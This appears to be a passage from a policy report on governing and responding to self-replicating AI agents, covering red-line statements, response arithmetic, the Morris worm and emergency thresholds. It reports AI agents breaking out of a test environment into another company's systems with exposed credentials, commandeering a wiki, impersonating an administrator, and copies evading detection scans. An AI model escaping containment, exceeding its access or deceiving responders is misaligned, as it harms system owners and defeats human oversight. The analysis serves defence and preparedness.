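Someone who downloaded an open-weight model and told it to spread through other people's TV boxes would be in much the same legal position as Morris. A court wouldn't need to decide whether the model was large enough to regulate, or whether each copy was complete. Many other countries have similar laws.

These laws usually require intent, so they may not apply to a person whose agent broke into computers without being told to. They also concern unauthorized access, so they don't cover an agent that rents and pays for a server and starts a copy of itself there. Like any criminal law, they mostly operate after the event, once investigators have found somebody to charge.

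### What the international statements say

Pan and colleagues write that many international statements list self-replication as a red line. Some do, but the wording varies more than this suggests.

| Statement | Who agreed to it | What it says about replication | When copying is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing, March 2024 | Leading Chinese and Western scientists | No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself | With explicit human approval and assistance |
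| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union | Replication is one way a system might evade human oversight and pose severe risks | With explicit human approval or permission |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations | One suggested ban covers systems able to replicate or greatly improve themselves | With explicit human authorisation |

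The governments in Seoul recognised a danger and agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, but they did not set a red line. China was not among them, although Chinese scientists had signed the stricter Beijing text two months earlier. The Global Call asks governments to agree on red lines, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. It gives replication as an example but leaves the choice of red lines to the governments. None of the three texts binds anyone, specifies a test or sets a penalty.

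All three allow copying if a human explicitly approves it, but this condition is hard to apply. Under the Seoul wording, an agent that spreads because a criminal told it to is replicating with human approval, even though the owners of the infected computers haven't agreed to it. The Beijing wording is stricter because it also requires human assistance. An agent that spread by itself on a criminal's orders would violate it, but so would ordinary cloud software that starts extra copies of an AI agent when demand rises, unless setting up the software in advance counts as assistance.

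Approval could also cover one copy or every copy descended from it. If a manager approves a copy and that copy makes 63 more, a lawyer could argue that the manager approved only the first or all 64. A usable rule would have to specify whose approval counts, including the computer owner's, and how many copies it covers.

The Beijing and Global Call texts are also hard to apply because they limit what a system is *able* to do without approval. A model that can install itself with approval can carry out the same steps without it. The wording makes more sense if "system" includes the restrictions around the model. For example, if an agent on a company server can't start a copy until a manager approves it, the system is unable to copy itself without approval, even if its model has the capability. But if the model's weights are public, anyone can build a system without those restrictions.

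The most detailed of the international proposals comes from two Chinese organisations, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which promotes AI safety. Their July 2025 framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits that no developer should cross. The lines divide models into three zones. A model in the green zone can go into routine use, and one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. Under the framework, developers should suspend the development or release of a model in the red zone. The laboratory also tests models against the framework, but cannot make other developers follow it.

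The laboratory's first results put most models in the green zone for self-replication, a few reasoning models in the yellow zone and none in the red. Seven months earlier, the Fudan researchers had announced that two weaker models had already "surpassed the self-replicating red line". The two groups defined the red line differently, so governments that agreed to ban crossing it would first have to choose a definition.

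### Limiting the ability, the copying or the harm

The disagreement about wording reflects a deeper one about what a limit should apply to. The Beijing scientists would limit a system's ability to copy itself. The Seoul statement addresses a system's ability or inclination to copy itself without human approval. SB 53 and OpenAI's 2025 framework focus on how much harm might result.

The best argument for limiting a model's ability to copy itself is that copying may be impossible to reverse. A developer can't take back published weights, and once an agent has spread through a million homes, somebody has to find every copy. Developers can test for the ability before either happens. But the ability is hard to limit because it consists largely of ordinary skills, such as transferring files, installing software and fixing errors. A model without them would be useless to anyone who manages computers.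 Small public models already have some of these skills, so a ban would come too late for them.

Limits on the most powerful systems wouldn't solve this either. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposed restricting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. There may be good reasons for this, but the copying agent could run on a model that anyone can already download.

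A limit on the act of unauthorised copying avoids this problem. It lets companies use capable agents and start as many authorised copies as they need, and it applies equally to large and small models. It also fits how companies manage their own agents, by requiring permission for each copy they couldn't easily stop. Its weakness is that nobody breaks the rule until the copying has begun. If an unauthorised copy doubles every five days and takes ten days to notice, there will be four copies by then.

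A harm threshold is a sensible way to decide how severely to punish someone. As its supporters can point out, most copying is harmless, and a rule that treats a laboratory demonstration like a disaster wastes effort. But a harm threshold works badly as a warning. Suppose the copying agent spreads without limit from a single computer, and each infection costs $500 to clean up. The damage would pass SB 53's threshold of $1 billion around day 105, but on day 90 it would be only about $131 million. If there were only a million suitable computers, the agent could infect them all and cause $500 million in damage without reaching the threshold.

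Estimating harm before it happens would help, and both SB 53 and OpenAI's framework are written in terms of risk. But the estimate would depend on the doubling time and the number of vulnerable computers, and nobody has measured either well outside a laboratory. Two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand, and a company that wanted to release a model could choose the lower figure.

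The three approaches suit different people. A limit on the ability makes most sense for a developer about to publish weights, because nobody can withhold them afterwards. It should use a demanding test, such as a reproduction number above one on a defended network, so that it doesn't cover every competent model. A limit on the act is more practical for people who run models, including downloaded ones. It could forbid anyone to start an AI agent, or knowingly leave one running, if the agent installs copies of itself on computers without their owners' permission. The owners could testify that they hadn't agreed, and the police and courts could enforce the rule as they do other computer crime laws. Courts could base the sentence on the amount of harm.

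This rule would still miss an agent that pays for its own servers, since the provider has agreed to rent them out. In that case, the copy lacks permission from a person willing to answer for it. Lawmakers could require providers to identify such a person before an account can run AI agents, and to ask again before the account exceeds an agreed number of servers.

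## Responding when copies escape

A limit on copying doesn't remove copies that are already loose. Somebody has to find them and remove them faster than they multiply. Six steps are involved:

1. Notice that something is spreading.
2. Confirm that it copies itself, and work out how.
3. Warn the people it may reach and the people who can help.
4. Stop new copies by closing the flaws they use or withholding something they need.
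5. Remove the existing copies.
6. Check that none remain.

If the copying agent escapes from a company's servers, the company can take the first two steps itself by reading its logs. Once it is spreading through household devices, many different people have to do the work.

| Step | Who would probably do it today | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Internet providers, security companies and groups that scan the internet | Few households watch their devices |
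| Confirm | Security researchers who capture a copy and take it apart | Legitimate users run the same public model |
| Warn others | National incident response teams, AI developers and device manufacturers | Whoever finds out first may keep quiet |
| Stop new copies | Manufacturers, internet providers and owners | Nobody can give orders to all of them |
| Remove existing copies | Owners, and sometimes police with a court's permission | Many owners won't know that they have a copy |
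| Check that none remain | Groups that scan the internet | Nobody has the job of declaring the outbreak over |

The warning step went differently in two recent incidents at OpenAI. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how the company's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI detected and investigated the behaviour, then identified other organisations whose exposed credentials the agents had used. It now plans to centralise its incident response. Neither incident involved a growing population of copies, so a delay in warning others didn't give copies time to double in number.

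### How fast responders must work

With its doubling time of 5 days, the copying agent reaches 1,024 copies if nobody notices it for 50 days. A day later there would be 1,176, so responders must remove 152, or about 13 per cent, just to get back to 1,024. The share they must remove each day to hold the number steady is

share = 1 − 2^(−1/T)

where T is the doubling time in days. Small differences around that figure have large effects, as this table shows for a clean-up that starts with 1,024 copies:

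| Share removed each day | What happens to the population | Days until one copy is left | Copies removed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Doubles every 21 days | Never | No limit |
| 13% | Stays about the same | Never | No limit |
| 20% | Halves every 8 days | 82 | About 2,900 |
| 30% | Halves every 3 days | 32 | About 1,800 |

If responders remove 20 per cent of copies a day, they have to clean almost three devices for every copy that existed when they started, because the remaining copies keep replicating. Stopping new copies makes the work much easier. In an earlier example, fixing half of the vulnerable devices lengthened the doubling time to about 23 days. Responders would then need to remove only 3 per cent of copies a day to hold the number steady, and removing 20 per cent a day would leave one copy after 36 days instead of 82.

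A real clean-up team can handle only a certain number of devices a day, however many copies exist. A team that can clean 200 a day removes the last copy in 11 days if it starts on day 50. By day 55 there are 2,048 copies, which produce about 300 more each day, so a team that starts then never catches up. Doubling the team would extend the deadline for starting by only five days.

Detecting the agent earlier helps much more. If somebody notices it after 25 days instead of 50, there are 32 copies instead of 1,024, and the same team can clean them all in a morning. Halving the time to detection reduces the number of copies to its square root, so at $500 per device the cleaning bill falls from $512,000 to $16,000.

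A clean-up that is almost complete may achieve very little. If responders remove 1,023 of 1,024 copies, the remaining copy can produce another 1,024 in 50 days. A single survivor might fail to copy itself and die out, which happens 56 per cent of the time with the reproduction number of 1.2 used earlier. If responders miss ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 0.3 per cent.

Checking that no copies remain takes repeated searches. A scan that detects one copy in ten has a 90 per cent chance of missing a single remaining copy. After 30 days, that copy could have become 64, and a repeat scan would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of missing them all. Similarly, the World Health Organization waits 42 days, twice the longest incubation period, before it declares an Ebola outbreak over. But an infected TV box may sit in a cupboard for a year before somebody plugs it in again,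 which is longer than any reasonable waiting period.

### The Morris worm

The internet's first large outbreak began on the evening of 2 November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 1989), many sites reported it within an hour. Within hours it had reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the internet's roughly 60,000 computers. If that took 12 hours, the number of infected computers doubled about once an hour. The copying agent would need about 63 days to reach the same number.

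People noticed the worm quickly because of a mistake in its design. Before installing itself, it checked whether the computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would program their computers to falsely report a copy, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often copies would reach the same computer, and computers filled up with copies until they became very slow or stopped. A worm limited to one copy per computer would have attracted far less attention.

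Programmers at several universities spent a night capturing the worm and taking it apart to confirm what it was. They found that it relied on two flaws in widely used system software and on weak passwords. By early morning, the University of California, Berkeley, had begun sending out fixes. Restarting a computer cleared the worm from its memory, but the worm soon came back if nobody had fixed the flaws.

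A friend of Morris's posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late to help. Some administrators had disconnected their computers for protection, which also cut them off from the emails containing the fixes. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) says there were no alerts, emergency teams or playbook in place. GAO found that the lack of a central body for internet security had made it harder to inform sites, coordinate the response and distribute repairs.

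University experts had removed the Internet worm from most sites after two days, but *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford's Purdue University report, describes disruption that lasted "many days". The worm did no permanent damage, though GAO noted that a few changes to the program could have made it very destructive.

Within weeks of the Morris worm, the Defense Department's research agency funded the first Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Today's national teams, which receive the reports required by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, follow the same model. GAO wanted a stronger central body that could set security policy for the whole internet. In June 1989, it also doubted that prosecution would be easy, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was untested in such cases and left some terms undefined. A jury convicted Morris seven months later, which settled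 much of that doubt.

Even after the worm outbreak, software suppliers and internet sites didn't always fix known flaws. In the months that followed, intruders used one such flaw to break into several sites. In one case the supplier hadn't provided a repair, and in another the site had received the repair but hadn't installed it.

### When copies can adapt

Programmers who understood one copy of the Morris worm understood them all, and a computer with the fixes and good passwords was safe from it. An agent that looks for other ways in, as the Toronto worm did, may keep spreading after a fix, though the fix reduces how many computers the agent can reach.

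An incomplete clean-up can also make the remaining copies harder to remove. Suppose 1,000 copies are loose, and ten of them have a change in their files that hides them from the responders' scan. The responders remove the other 990, and the outbreak seems to be over. After about 33 days there are 1,000 copies again, and if they have all inherited the change, the scan can't detect any of them. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way. *Personality self-replicators* warns that once such agents are spreading, evolution could make the threat escalate quickly.

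Responders can use several detection methods at once, since a copy that escapes a scan for certain files may still produce unusual network traffic. They can also scan for the file containing the copying agent's weights, which are the same in every copy unless an agent retrains them. Legitimate users have the same file, so responders would also need some other sign, such as a missing login record, to identify the infected devices.

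Copies that can write messages may interfere with the response. Moody reports that the agents on the German wiki created an account whose name looked like an administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. In 1988, administrators could safely follow instructions from an anonymous email because the worm couldn't have written it. A response team that fights AI agents should sign its instructions digitally and agree in advance on how to confirm them by telephone.

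### Deciding that it is an emergency

Somebody must decide when an unusual program on a few devices has become an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear threshold for that decision. It includes autonomous replication among the warning signs that people could lose control of an AI system.

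The first gaps Somani and colleagues found are in detection. Governments and companies don't agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or what the best warning signs are. Detection relies mostly on AI developers testing their own models and monitoring them after release, with little outside checking. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential for containment but possibly insufficient, especially if the AI already controls significant resources.

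They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. They also want developers to write escalation procedures and practise them, and governments to consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and keep track of computing resources. This advice is sensible for an escape from a developer's own servers, but it offers less for the copying agent, whose developer released the weights long ago and has nothing left to monitor. In that case, internet providers and national response teams would need to have procedures and practise them.

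Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that loss of control comes in degrees. They placed 12 scenarios from earlier writing on two scales: severity, which reflects how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which reflects how hard it is to stop. From these they derived three categories:

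- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain, and falls below the economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues hope that clearer categories will help officials recognise early warnings without raising the alarm over minor events, though they don't treat the boundaries as exact. Self-replicating agents are hard to categorise because one outbreak can move between categories without any change in the agents' behaviour. On day 50, the copying agent's damage of about half a million dollars looks like a deviation, but by day 120 it could reach the $470 million estimated earlier. An official who watched only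 severity would see little reason to act at first, even though persistence is high from the beginning because the copies have no common off switch.

A better trigger might be the first confirmed copy of a copy on a computer whose owner didn't agree to it. Investigators could confirm this from the files and logs of two or three infected devices, without waiting for serious harm. This trigger would exclude laboratory demonstrations and a company's own agents. It would produce some false alarms, since many outbreaks die out early, but the first response could be just a warning to internet providers.

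Waiting to find out who is responsible would do more harm. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises included a scenario in which participants played senior US national security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correct attribution emerged as a key need, because the right international response depends on it. The participants did not learn that uncontrolled agents were behind the attack until about a week after it began. The copying agent would multiply by 2.6 in that time. Governments may need attribution before they confront another country, but closing a flaw or isolating an infected home is equally useful whether a criminal, a state or nobody is directing the copies.

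Stix and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that society will avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They expect companies and governments to give AI systems more access and more important work. Even if researchers could make AI systems share human aims, an ordinary malfunction could still start an incident. The argument is theoretical, and they give no probability estimate. Their call for broad emergency plans that are easy to put into effect doesn't depend on this argument, because a plan for escaped copies would also be useful against ordinary computer worms.

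### Would ordinary malware response cope?

Sceptics can point to almost four decades of practice since the Morris worm. Most countries have response teams, security companies share samples within hours, and police have learned to dismantle botnets. In December 2023, for example, a US court allowed the FBI to delete malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers that Chinese state hackers had taken over.

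One obvious weakness of the technology is that large models create conspicuous traffic on monitored networks. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, cited in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, thinks that even moderate monitoring would change the outcome of Palisade's tests. Another weakness is that models small enough for cheap hardware make mistakes. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls the lights in his house and gave it a list of three devices, and it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list.

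Slow spread helps defenders. Administrators had hours to respond to the Morris worm in 1988, while people facing the copying agent would have weeks to analyse it, write a fix and organise the clean-up. But they would get those weeks only if somebody noticed it. The Morris worm was easy to notice because it crashed computers, whereas the first sign of a small model on a TV box may be a stuttering film. A population that grows from one copy to 32 in 25 days would also hardly show up in statistics.

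Poorly secured home devices weaken the sceptics' case further, because the sceptics' best evidence comes from companies whose staff watch the network, and households have no such staff. Henry (2026), in *Relative Deterrence*, counted 52 devices connected to his home router and argues that most of them have been safe only because no attacker would bother with them. A human attacker with limited time moves on to easier targets, but software that costs its owner nothing to run can try every device. This argument is persuasive for devices with useful memory and processors, though a smart light bulb has too little of either to run a model.

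Some owners never update their computers, a long-standing problem that existing methods haven't solved. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used, and infected millions of computers. An unusually large coalition of companies and researchers blocked the internet addresses it could use to receive instructions. The worm stopped being much of a danger, but a decade later it was still on hundreds of thousands of computers. Blocking addresses would achieve less against an AI agent that carries its own instructions and model, because it wouldn't need to contact anyone.

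Cleaning a device without fixing it is also a poor use of time. The FBI's repair of the routers included a block against reinfection, but restarting a router removed it. Henry highlights a similar point in the Anthropic study, that a self-replicating model doesn't need administrator access and many devices can be reinfected after a restart. If 200 cleaned devices become vulnerable again every day, the team that seemed to win in 11 days may be cleaning some devices twice.

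The sceptics are probably right about company networks, where existing methods would detect most copies and administrators could install fixes. On household devices, those methods would probably limit the number of copies without eliminating them, as they did with Conficker. That could still be tolerable if the remaining copies did little harm, but someone would have to keep scanning for them for years.

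### Shutting down the internet and other drastic measures

If a dangerous AI had spread around the world and ordinary methods had failed, a government might consider more extreme measures. Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's study of robots, examined three that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: setting off nuclear explosions high above the Earth to create an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and sending specialised "tool AI" to fight the rogue one. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports his conclusion that none is reliable and each could do enormous damage to everyone else.

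A nuclear electromagnetic pulse would work by disabling electronics over a wide area. In 1962, an American nuclear test about 250 miles above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii. Deliberately setting off a pulse over other countries could provoke nuclear retaliation, and it would destroy equipment at hospitals and power companies along with the AI's.

Shutting down the internet would be difficult because its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site, says a government could try to interfere with the gateway protocols through which separate networks exchange traffic, but the many cables and alternative routes might make a complete shutdown practically impossible. Even a complete shutdown would do little against the copying agent. Each copy has its weights on its own device, so if 1,024 copies existed when the connection went down, roughly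 1,024 would be ready to continue when it came back. Manufacturers also couldn't send updates during the shutdown. Administrators who cut themselves off from the network in 1988 made the same mistake on a much smaller scale.

Releasing a second program to remove the first can cause further disruption. In August 2003, somebody released a worm called Welchia that deleted another worm, Blaster, and downloaded Microsoft's fix for the flaw Blaster exploited. Welchia's searches for new computers produced so much traffic that they disrupted networks. A private person who released an AI agent to do the same would also be entering computers without permission, which Robert Morris was prosecuted for after releasing his 1988 worm.

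Vermeer analyzed only measures with global reach, so his pessimism doesn't apply to more local ones, such as an internet provider disconnecting one infected home or a cloud company stopping one customer's servers. These measures cause little collateral damage, and the company can reverse them in minutes if they turn out to be wrong.

### Recovering stray robot cells

Suppose a former employee takes a robot cell to a rented hall and sets it to work. If nobody interferes, there are 64 cells after 360 days, spread across several halls. The response steps are the same as for the copying agent, but responders can take them in a more convenient order because they can stop new copies from being made before finding the existing ones.

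Each new cell needs a controller that the cells can't make. Once the company discovers the theft, it can ask the manufacturer to stop delivering controllers, and the police can seize any they find. The 64 cells might still finish any copies they already have controllers for, so their number could double once more, to 128. After that it can't rise unless somebody has hidden more controllers.

While controllers are available, the police must remove about 1.1 per cent of the cells each day to hold the number steady. Without controllers, the cells can't multiply, so the clean-up has no minimum speed. The police could remove one a week and still finish in about two and a half years. A missed cell could still make brackets and injure somebody, but it couldn't restart the growth.

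Seizing supplied parts may therefore be enough to stop the machines from multiplying, though each existing machine could still be dangerous. If the thieves switched to a different controller, the police would have to look for the cells themselves, which weigh several tonnes each, use as much electricity as a factory and need regular deliveries of steel.
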